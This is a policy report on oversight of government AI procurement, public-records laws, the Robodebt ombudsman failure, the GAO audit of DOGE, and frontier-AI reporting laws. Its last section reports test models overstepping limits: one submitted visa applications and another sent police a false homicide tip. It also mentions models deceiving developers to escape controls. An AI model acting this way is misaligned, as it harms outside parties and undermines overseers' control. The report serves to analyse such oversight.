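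Suppliers sometimes include AI that the buyer did not ask for. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot that was not in the requirements. GAO warns that when suppliers introduce AI this way, the contract may lack terms for dealing with problems such as a model that becomes less reliable over time.

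The buyer can also discover a weakness and fail to record it. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, and FEMA later renewed its use of that supplier for another 12 months. The supplier had therefore at least been warned of a weakness that the next FEMA official to use the contract might not know about. FEMA has since retired both systems.

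None of the four agencies required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, and all four agreed to start. Officials at Maven, a military program that analyses satellite and aerial images, found that they could not hold suppliers to account under the vague early contracts, so they improved later ones by adding performance requirements.

### Are the suppliers right to keep secrets?

Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy. NEC's manager said that the company had put great care, effort and money into its training data, and a rival that learned where the data came from could copy the collection more cheaply. Details of how a system works and where it runs may help an attacker. If claimants knew that the fraud tool ignored scores below 80, and which records raised a score, some could arrange their claims to keep their scores below 80.

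These reasons justify less secrecy than suppliers sometimes claim. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the risk of evasion justifies hiding the threshold from the public, but not the error rates. A supplier might lose sales if it published poor test results, but buyers are supposed to avoid poor products. All three are reasons to keep a fact from the public, not from an overseer that can keep it confidential. Suppliers may doubt that an overseer can do this, since officials sometimes leave to work for rivals, and trade-secret exemptions in freedom-of-information law may not protect every document.

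Confidential inspection deals with much of this. An expert examines the code, data and logs at the supplier's office and reports only the conclusions. This is the best way to find out why a system makes a particular mistake. But experts are scarce. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had trouble getting access to people with the right technical knowledge. The public also has to trust the inspector, and a strict confidentiality agreement can prevent the inspector from warning other overseers.

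Test access means the agency, or someone it appoints, runs its own cases through the system and sees only the results. For the fraud tool, the agency could take 400 past claims that caseworkers had confirmed as honest, half of them from people who had moved home. If the error rates were as described earlier, the tool would flag about 32 of the 200 movers and five of the other 200. The agency would find the problem without seeing any code or training data, and would no longer depend on the supplier's willingness to test.

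A test covers only what the tester thinks to check, and only the version tested. The contract therefore needs to require the supplier to give notice of updates and allow new tests. The supplier should not see the test cases in advance, because it could adjust the software to pass them.

Standard contract terms would save each agency from negotiating its own. Officials at the agencies GAO examined said they had been left to work out AI purchasing for themselves, and that vetted terms would help. Standard terms may raise prices or put off some suppliers, and one set won't suit both a chatbot and a face-matching system. But almost any contract for a high-impact use would benefit from a right to test, access to logs, notice of changes and permission to share results with overseers. Inspection could then be kept for cases where the supplier can't explain a test result.

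### What the purchasing rules require

In the United States, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) sets the main rules. It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025, and older contracts when agencies renew or extend them. GAO's cases all involved contracts awarded before then, so they don't show whether the new rules work.

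Contracts must state who owns the data and the intellectual property. Agencies' procedures should ensure that the agencies can keep using whatever they need to operate and monitor a system. According to GAO, the memorandum also directs agencies to include terms on testing, and says that suppliers should not have access to the data used in independent evaluations. But it only encourages agencies to obtain documents "where appropriate".

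The rules don't cover several of the routes described above. They exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them, and AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work. Agencies must consider making contractors disclose such use, but they don't have to require it. A free trial is probably excluded too, because it involves no tender or contract award. The agency's AI inventory should still list the trial if the chief AI officer hears about it.

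GSA has proposed a standard clause that would close part of this gap. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI in general. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), it would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used to perform the contract. After suppliers objected, GSA published a substantially revised version in June 2026. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the revised clause would bind the whole supply chain, including companies with no direct government contract.

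That would help with hidden subcontractors, but the revised clause applies only where a large language model processes government data, so it would not cover most fraud-scoring and face-matching tools. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also mentions that the duty to provide documentation has an exception for trade secrets. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a suppliers' association, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

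Britain's general purchasing law, the Procurement Act 2023, took effect in February 2025. For most contracts worth more than £5m, it requires public bodies to publish the contract and to set and report on performance indicators. They may withhold commercially sensitive information if the public interest favours secrecy. Separate government guidance suggests optional questions for buyers to ask about a bidder's use of AI. Neither the Act nor the guidance gives the buyer an automatic right to test an algorithm. A British police force that signs a contract without negotiating that right must still make reasonable inquiries about bias under the Bridges judgment, and may have to pay the supplier extra for the access it needs.

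## How do records laws decide what can be found out later?

A contract may give the hypothetical benefits agency access to its supplier's files, but a journalist or claimant's lawyer seeking them two years later has to rely on records law. A request for the fraud tool's error rates succeeds only if someone wrote them down, nobody has deleted them, the document legally counts as the agency's, and no exemption covers it. An auditor with legal powers can often obtain a document that is exempt or doesn't count as the agency's, but not one that was never written or has been deleted.

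### Was a record made, and did anyone keep it?

The US Supreme Court held in Kissinger v. Reporters Committee (1980) that the federal Freedom of Information Act gives access to records agencies have made and kept, but does not require agencies to make or keep any. Britain's Freedom of Information Act likewise covers only what a public body holds when the request arrives. In Britain, deleting information to block a request is a crime, but deleting it on a routine schedule before anyone asks for it is not.

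AI systems can easily fail at this stage because software keeps only what somebody designed it to keep, unlike a paper file, which survives until somebody throws it away. The fraud tool might recalculate a score each time a caseworker opens a file and save only the latest one. When the supplier lowers the threshold from 80 to 70, the new setting might overwrite the old one. The supplier might also keep logs for only 90 days when an appeal takes a year.

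### Whose record is it?

Forsham v. Harris (1980) concerned a federally funded study in which university doctors compared treatments for diabetes. Their results suggested that a common drug increased deaths from heart disease, and critics asked the government for the raw data. The government had a contractual right to take the data but had never used it. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency has created or obtained. A right to inspect the fraud tool's logs would therefore not bring them under the Act, and an agency that wanted to avoid questions could leave the logs with the supplier.

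In 2007, Congress extended the Act to records that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". That covers files the agency pays a company to store, but probably not tests that a supplier ran for its own purposes.

The British Act is broader because it covers information that someone else holds on behalf of a public authority, even if they were not hired to manage records. Whether a supplier holds information on the authority's behalf depends largely on the contract and on why the supplier has it. In both countries, a clause stating that the agency owns the logs would strengthen a requester's case.

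### When is the supplier's information exempt?

Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader (2019) began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop took in food stamps. Courts had generally let agencies withhold commercial information that companies had to provide only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary.

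The fraud tool's supplier would therefore not have to show that a rival could profit from knowing the tool's error rates. An agency that signs a confidentiality clause also helps create the exemption it may later rely on. But a 2016 federal law requires an agency to reasonably foresee harm from disclosure before it withholds a record. An appeals court held in Seife v. FDA (2022) that this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The ruling restores part of the older protection for requesters, at least in that court's jurisdiction.

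In Britain, an authority can withhold trade secrets and commercially damaging information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. A separate exemption protects information that a supplier gave in confidence.

| What the requester wants | US federal law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation that stayed with the supplier | Not an agency record | Probably not held on the authority's behalf |
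| Logs on the supplier's server | Covered if the supplier stores them as the agency's records; otherwise doubtful | Probably covered if keeping them is part of the service |
| The supplier's test results, copied to the agency | Covered, but often exempt as confidential | Covered, subject to the commercial and confidence exemptions |
| Results of the agency's own tests | Covered; the commercial exemption applies only where they reveal the supplier's information | Covered, though the authority may still argue commercial harm |

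The last row shows another reason for an agency to run its own tests. American police forces and most welfare offices are subject to state records laws. These laws differ, but the same four obstacles usually arise.

### The police reports with no first draft

Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that turns their audio into a draft police report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, fill in the gaps and sign it. Prosecutors use these reports to decide on charges, and judges use them to decide whether to hold someone before trial.

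The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in July 2025 using police records and the company's manuals. It found that the program did not save the first draft or any later one. Officers who used another company's records system pasted the text into that system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the Draft One window.

When Axon spoke to police, its product manager told a panel that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices". Another Axon manager argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. The comparison is weak because Draft One, whose accuracy is in question, writes the first version instead of the officer.

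This is unusually direct evidence of strategic ignorance, because Axon said whom the missing record was meant to help. But it doesn't show that the company knew of particular errors and wanted to hide them.

Suppose a report states that a man made a threatening gesture. The program works from sound alone, so the officer may have added the gesture, or the program may have inferred it from something that was said. Without the first draft, a court has only the officer's memory to show which happened. EFF also worried that the program might turn a suspect's "yeah", said only to show that he was listening, into agreement or a confession. The recording would usually reveal that mistake, but it would not show whether the officer had read the sentence before signing the report. Running the program again might produce a different draft, so it would not answer that question either.

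The loss is greater for anyone who wants to calculate an error rate. Criminologist Ian Adams could study how long reports took in Manchester, New Hampshire, because the system kept time stamps, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). But nobody could count how often officers corrected the AI, because there was nothing to compare with the final reports.

Some police forces could not list the reports they had written with AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that Draft One reports were "not searchable". But the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for the program's name, which the office's policy required in every AI-written report. The police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to isolate theirs for a journalist until Axon, the program's supplier, which tracked the reports internally, exported the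 data.

### California's SB 524

California requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a police report for as long as they keep the report itself. They must also keep a record of who used the AI program and which footage it processed. A report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose this and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. These rules come from Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025. It became section 13663 of the California Penal Code and took effect on 1 January 2026.

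Public defenders sponsored SB 524, and associations of police chiefs and officers opposed it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft (California Legislature, 2025).

Axon added an option to retain the original draft, which its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) dates to December 2025 and attributes to new legislation. The company built this feature within about two months, having previously chosen to leave it out. The guide also describes a usage report covering all of a force's officers, which EFF had not found in the earlier manuals.

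The option is off by default, so a California police force that buys Draft One and doesn't change the settings would break the law. A second setting deletes drafts along with the recordings they came from. Axon warns forces not to use it if they must keep reports for longer than recordings, but a force that missed the warning could lose its first drafts early.

Even a correctly configured system doesn't keep everything that goes into a draft. Before the program writes, an officer can dictate or type extra details for it to include. The log shows that the officer did this, but the system doesn't store the words. If the threatening gesture appears in the first draft but not in the audio, an auditor still can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the program invented it. Officers can also generate a draft from their own account, without a recording. Storing what officers dictate or type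 would let auditors check where such details came from, but the statute doesn't clearly require it.

The statute applies to programs that draft from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. It may not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and pastes the answer into a report.

Seventeen days before the law took effect, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department told staff in a newsletter, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), to follow the law and said that a formal policy should come later. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that San Diego's police, who had banned AI-written reports, asked suppliers on 31 July 2026 for information about programs worth between $500,000 and $3m. Any program they buy will have to work with the retention rule.

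It is harder to find out whether forces comply. The section contains no penalty and doesn't require forces to report to anyone. A defence lawyer might discover a breach by asking for a first draft and learning that there isn't one. The public is less likely to discover a breach, because California's records law lets police withhold most investigative files. SB 524 is therefore more useful to courts than to outside researchers.

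Elsewhere, prosecutors have set their own terms. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses police reports written with AI. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that police in Arizona received an email about disclosing AI use in their narratives.

Stored drafts could also help show whether a vendor's commercial interests affect police reports. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a company selling both the report-writing program and other police equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment. He presents this as a risk, not as something companies have done. An auditor could compare a few hundred first drafts with the matching recordings to check whether Axon's program tends to leave out Tasers, which the company also makes.

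### Officials' conversations with chatbots

A chatbot log can show what an official asked, what the chatbot proposed and how much of that reached the final decision. Neither American nor British law exempts a conversation merely because it was with a machine. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist obtained ChatGPT conversations that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had held as a minister. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department had refused to release his whole history, which mixed official and personal use, but released the official part after the magazine narrowed its request. Later that year, journalists in Washington state used the state's records law to get thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham.

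Those requests worked because the logs still existed. Users can delete ChatGPT conversations or choose a temporary mode that keeps them out of the history. In workplace versions, an administrator can usually set how long conversations are kept. If a caseworker uses a personal account, the agency may never have a copy of the conversation.

The rules for private messaging don't fit chatbots well. A 2014 US law requires federal employees who conduct official business on a private account to copy the record to an official account within 20 days. But the law defines electronic messages as communication between individuals, so this requirement may not cover exchanges with a chatbot. The general duty to preserve federal records still applies. Under 2023 British guidance on WhatsApp and similar channels, officials should transfer significant information to government systems, but they must judge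 what is significant themselves.

The US National Archives lets agencies destroy short-lived working records once they no longer need them. That would cover an official's request for an AI system to correct some grammar, but it should not cover a request for reasons to refuse someone's benefits. The official who typed the request will often be the one who decides which kind it is.

AI use that is missing from official records can still come to light by chance. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted that an immigration agent had asked ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report from a brief description and some pictures. She knew because a body camera had recorded the agent doing it.

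### Do records requests suit algorithms?

Hannah Bloch-Wehba, an American law professor, argues in *Transparency's AI Problem* (2021) that records laws are poorly suited to algorithms. She says government by algorithm magnifies existing weaknesses in freedom-of-information law. Agencies hand public work to private companies, secrecy rules protect those companies, and agencies disclose information only when someone requests it. She wants the public to take part in continuing oversight, through arrangements independent of suppliers and representative of the people affected.

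With Draft One, the supplier decided which records would exist, and EFF could ask about the program only because it knew the name. EFF narrowed its request to ten reports after seeing the estimated cost of the Florida reports and another large batch from Lake Havasu, Arizona. Ten reports can illustrate a problem but are too few to measure how common it is. Even if ten randomly chosen reports contained no serious errors, the true share of reports with serious errors could plausibly be as high as 26%, since a rate of 26% would produce ten clean reports about one time in twenty.

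But requests have exposed things that no other channel did. EFF's investigation relied on them, as did the lawsuit that revealed immigration tools missing from a public inventory. Emails released to Forbes showed officers in Lafayette complaining that Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in details such as names and number plates, made mistakes and slowed them down. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a request to obtain a government analysis that found uneven outcomes from a model for vetting claims for benefit advances, though the department blacked out which groups were affected. Bloch-Wehba's argument therefore supports adding routine publication and audits more strongly than it supports relying less on requests.

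### Would officials write less down?

A common objection to wider access is that people who expect disclosure will telephone instead of writing, which leaves overseers with fewer records. Robert Hazell and colleagues at University College London interviewed British officials for a study published in 2010 and found little evidence that the Freedom of Information Act had had this effect. However, missing records are hard to count, and officials who avoid writing things down may not admit it. An anecdote from the Frederick police also suggests that a records request does not always stop people from writing candidly. After receiving one about AI-written reports, an administrator emailed Axon: "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

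Axon's missing drafts are better evidence for the objection, because the company cited disclosure as its reason for not keeping them. *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, an essay from the Knight Institute at Columbia University, describes a similar incentive in American environmental and health regulation, arguing that the law sometimes rewards agencies for using opaque tools.

A law can make software save its output, as California's did, but it cannot make a nervous official write down a frank doubt. The objection is therefore weak against keeping scores, settings and first drafts. It is stronger against releasing every question an official types into a chatbot, because the official can switch to a private phone. Both countries already have exemptions for internal deliberation, which can keep a tentative question from being published while still letting an auditor or a court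 get the log.

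## What happens when an overseer depends on the overseen body for its facts?

An auditor who asks for a log usually gets it from the organisation under audit. That organisation decides where to search, what to send and how to explain it, much as AI companies do when they report on their own models. This arrangement is inexpensive and works well enough when officials are candid. Officials in Australia's Robodebt scheme were not candid, and the overseer ended up appearing to endorse an unlawful programme.

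Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used an automated rule to claim money back from people who had received social security benefits. The rule involved no machine learning, and a clerk could have done the arithmetic by hand. The case matters for AI partly because nobody can blame an opaque model for what the overseer failed to establish.

### How averaging produced debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared that total with the earnings people had reported. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't document their answer, the department's system spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights and treated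 the average as their earnings in each one.

Suppose a woman earns $13,000 between July and December, then loses her job and lives on benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefit. The system divides $13,000 by 26 and calculates that she earned $500 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been overpaid by $200 in each of 13 fortnights, or $2,600 in total. A 10% penalty raises the supposed debt to $2,860, though she owes nothing. If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the department might have averaged her earnings over those dates and found no debt, so the result could depend on how carefully somebody had filled in a form.

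Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. It reported in July 2023, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces long passages of the report. Before Robodebt, compliance officers asked employers for records and used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Robodebt made people prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments. The department went ahead even though a pilot had suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

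The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the process broke social security law. It repaid $746m to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751bn.

### What the Ombudsman asked for and received

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a chance to stop the scheme much earlier. The office opened an investigation on 10 January 2017 after a wave of complaints and asked Human Services for documents, including legal advice, according to its *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

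The most important advice came from a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. In 2014 it had received internal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, recounts the Royal Commission's finding that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, did not mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. The department later sent the Ombudsman the 2014 advice together with new advice from 2017. The Royal Commission considered the 2017 advice wrong and the product of pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

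According to an explanation sent with the two documents, Human Services had changed its plans for averaging after Social Services raised concerns in 2015, the scheme therefore no longer needed new legislation, and the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. The Royal Commission found all three claims false. The original instructions to the lawyers would have shown that the last claim was false, and the Commission found that officials had deliberately withheld them.

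The Ombudsman eventually received the adverse advice, but with a false account of what it meant. A rule that only required departments to hand over their legal advice would not have prevented this.

Human Services was meanwhile working on the Ombudsman's report. Jason McNamara, a former senior official at the department, readily admitted to the Royal Commission that he had tried to influence the Ombudsman, and InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) says senior Human Services figures "effectively co-wrote" it. Overseers often show drafts to the organisations they criticise, and fairness usually requires it. But an overseer with no evidence of its own has little basis for judging the changes those organisations suggest.

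The Ombudsman's draft report on robodebt raised questions about legality that the final version dropped, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). The version published in April 2017 identified several flaws but did not call income averaging unlawful. Louise Macleod, a senior assistant ombudsman, testified that her team had been worried about averaging but that she could not persuade the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to include those worries, The Canberra Times reported. She first saw 2014 emails about the legal problems at the hearing.

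Deception therefore explains only part of the failure. Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had doubted the departments' advice and should have referred the question to a tribunal. The Royal Commission found that by not seeking outside legal advice he had failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation", as quoted in The Canberra Times. That seems right. Although the Ombudsman's office depended on the departments for their files, it had the statute and a description of averaging, which were enough to form its own view on whether averaging was lawful.

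Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, then used the report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the report's omissions and lack of clarity had given Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy", The Canberra Times reported. Nine years later, the NACC still wrote in its own account that the Ombudsman had determined that the system met legislative requirements. When the Ombudsman's office raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, officials replied that averaging used the best available evidence, and the scheme continued for another year.

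### Advice left in draft

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the law did not support income averaging, and the department did not have it finalised.

Lawyers often send a draft so that the client can correct the facts before they sign a final version. A client who dislikes the conclusion can leave the draft unanswered. The advice then stays a draft without anyone having to reject or destroy it. Officials can later say that the department has no final advice against the scheme, and a search for final advice will miss the draft. This is one way to handle what Rayner called uncomfortable knowledge. A department may also leave advice in draft for innocent reasons, such as dropping the policy or not wanting to pay for more work, and an outsider who finds an old draft can't easily tell which reason applied.

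The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that both departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record the decision not to, with reasons. An overseer would then have a document to ask for and someone to question about it, though nobody would be forced to follow the advice. Officials could still avoid the rule by phoning a lawyer for an opinion before commissioning written advice.

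### Deceit and disorder

The Royal Commission called Social Services' explanation to the Ombudsman dishonest, and wrote that some Human Services staff had shown an "alarming readiness" to mislead. But it blamed culture for the department's failure to confront the pilot's results. Managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved, and briefings to the minister in 2016 left out the problems that staff were reporting.

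The tax office did not know exactly how Human Services was using its data. The protocol between them dated from 2004 and did not describe the current process. Tax officials tried to find out more, but Human Services' lack of transparency hindered them. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. Human Services may have reviewed individual cases, but neither department examined the scheme as a whole in response to the deaths.

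These failures look much more like structural secrecy, though pressure to save money made some of them convenient. They also made the later deceit easier, because an honest official asked about error rates might have given the overseer a cheerful answer and believed it. The British data protection regulator's late discovery of bias in police software may be another failure of this kind.

### What the evidence was worth

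The Royal Commission referred six people to NACC, which at first declined to investigate. AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that this decision was overturned after NACC's inspector found misconduct by NACC's head. In March 2026, NACC published its finding that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for cabinet. Social Services had therefore been misled itself before it misled the Ombudsman. NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the minister for Social Services in 2015 and later prime minister.

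Neither Wilson nor Withnell will face prosecution on these findings. The NACC says that key admissions made during its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and that the remaining evidence was not enough.

The Royal Commission's evidence mattered more in the civil case. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, victims received about $112m in 2022 under an earlier settlement, which their lawyers appealed in September 2024. SBS, the public broadcaster, notes that the first settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475m in compensation, more than four times the earlier amount. About 125,000 people registered for a share, an average of $3,800 each. Administration and legal costs bring the new settlement to $548.5m, and The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's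 total cost to the government at more than $2.4bn.

### When agencies refuse to answer

American auditors recently met open resistance. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025, placed teams in federal agencies, where they had wide access to computer systems. GAO spent 18 months examining that access at six agencies. GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) gives the results, and Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) adds some of the agencies' replies.

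| Agency | What it told GAO about access | What it told GAO about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Various levels of access to eight systems | Six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training; no evidence for the rest |
| Department of Education | Two of six team members had access; no details of the level | Five of six had signed the rules for using its systems |
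| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial information | One background check under way and one from 2017, with no confirmation that the person had passed |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information | Nothing |
| Small Business Administration | Nothing | Nothing |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Nothing | Nothing |

The first four agencies reported that DOGE staff had access to more than 23 systems, some containing personal information. GAO could not determine whether the staff could view or change that information.

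*Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. One was NOAA, whose general counsel doubted that GAO could audit at the request of a committee's ranking member (its senior minority-party member). The objection looks weak, because federal law also lets GAO start an evaluation on its own initiative. The first three agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that it had often obtained such information, including from these agencies, and kept it confidential.

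The GAO audit was frustrating, but it did less damage than the Ombudsman's. No minister could cite GAO's report as proof that the data was safe. Its readers know what is missing, down to one person's signature at the Department of Education, and can ask for it. The Ombudsman's readers could not do the same, because even the Ombudsman did not know what was missing. In Pozen's terms, the agencies were keeping shallow secrets, while the Australian departments had kept a much deeper one.

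Even when an agency openly refuses to provide information, somebody has to be willing to act on the refusal. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that the Department of Education also delayed giving GAO information under President Biden, until members of Congress intervened. Everyone who requested the DOGE audit was in the minority party, which normally cannot issue a committee subpoena alone. GAO can sue for records, but in its best-known attempt, over Vice-President Cheney's energy task force, a judge ruled in 2002 that it had no standing. Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue in 2017. Delay helps an agency in any case. DOGE's temporary organisation shut down on 4 July 2026, twelve weeks before the audit report appeared.

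Partial answers also carry the Australian risk, because an auditor may believe them. GAO tries to guard against this. It asked the health department for screenshots and a walk-through of its systems to check the department's account, and had to follow up on both requests, according to beSpacific's *Agencies won’t hand over records for investigation into how DOGE accessed data*.

### Which powers change the outcome

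Compelled documents made the largest difference in Australia. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information, and received more than 958,000 documents. It relied heavily on emails and briefs because there was little direct evidence of what had happened. The Ombudsman also had formal powers to demand documents and question people on oath, but it made its 2017 request under section 8 of its Act, which relies more on the department's cooperation. To be sufficient, an order would have had to cover the 2014 advice as well as the instructions, the drafts and the emails around them.

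Sworn questioning works best once the overseer has the documents and can make a witness explain a particular email. Such questioning produced McNamara's admission and Macleod's account of the argument inside the Ombudsman's office. The NACC case shows the risk that compelled testimony may be useless for prosecuting the people who gave it. An overseer that mainly wants to stop a harmful system should usually accept that risk.

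An overseer with direct access does not have to rely on the official's account. If the pilot's 60% had held, a random sample of 50 Robodebt cases would have included about 30 with a probably inaccurate debt, and the Ombudsman's staff could have checked them against payslips. In the United States, GAO used sign-in logs from the National Labor Relations Board to reach a firm finding about DOGE. But GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) covers only 16 April to 25 July 2025, and the Daily Herald reports that the board's inspector general is separately investigating a whistleblower's allegations of improper access. Sign-in logs also show only who signed in on the dates they cover, so similar records would not have helped the Ombudsman discover that averaging was illegal.

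A read-only account at the hypothetical benefits agency would let the ministry see the fraud tool's threshold and scores without relying on a summary. The ministry would still need its own lawyer and some staff with time to use the account.

Australia has mostly strengthened the duty to cooperate. The Royal Commission recommended that agency heads and staff have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, that the Ombudsman gain an information power like one the Auditor-General has, and that the office log its communications with departments. NACC says the reforms to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in place and should be enough to prevent a repeat. That may be optimistic, because the duty should help with slow or disorganised departments but probably won't stop an official who is prepared to lie to an investigator. The log and the information power are more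 likely to catch the lie.

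## What do governments know about the models inside AI companies?

Australia's Ombudsman knew that Robodebt existed, but a government may not know that an AI company has a powerful new model until the company releases it. Before release, it is an internal model, which the company has trained and may use itself.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company's models move from research in closed-off environments to use by staff, and then to release. OpenAI now reviews a model before each move. Rules that begin at release don't yet apply to a model that only staff use. Such a model may write the company's software, run its experiments and help build the next model, so its mistakes can spread into systems the company relies on.

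Models can also affect people outside the company before release. In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August and one in May. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that police in Philadelphia had also received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model. The State Department had processed none of the applications, so the harm was slight, but it had not known that a model was submitting them.

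### What three laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require some reporting on the most powerful models. The two state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500m. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25. The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which sets the EU deadlines given below for reporting test results and incidents.

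| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Existence of a model | Public report by the day of release | Public report by the day of release | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it |
| Internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Similar summary, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No regular report |
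| Test results | Public summary by the day of release | Public summary by the day of release | Detailed report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the day of release |
| Serious incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |

The California column shows SB 53 as the governor signed it in September 2025, and the New York column includes the amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law.

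Of these duties, only the European notice can reveal a model that is still in training. But the Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. A model that a company uses purely for internal processes normally falls outside it, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exempts a model that only helps its researchers. The argument weakens once the model writes the code for a product that Europeans use.

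California's three-monthly summary is the most direct attempt to cover internal use, but a company must summarise only "any assessment" it has made, so if it made none, it has nothing to send. SB 53 does require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages risks from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that a model gets round human oversight. An official who receives no summary for a model can't tell whether OpenAI decided the model didn't need assessing or whether the model doesn't exist.

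California requires AI developers to report only four kinds of incident: access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, from one incident. Twenty visa applications probably fit none of these categories, so the law would have let Anthropic keep quiet about them.

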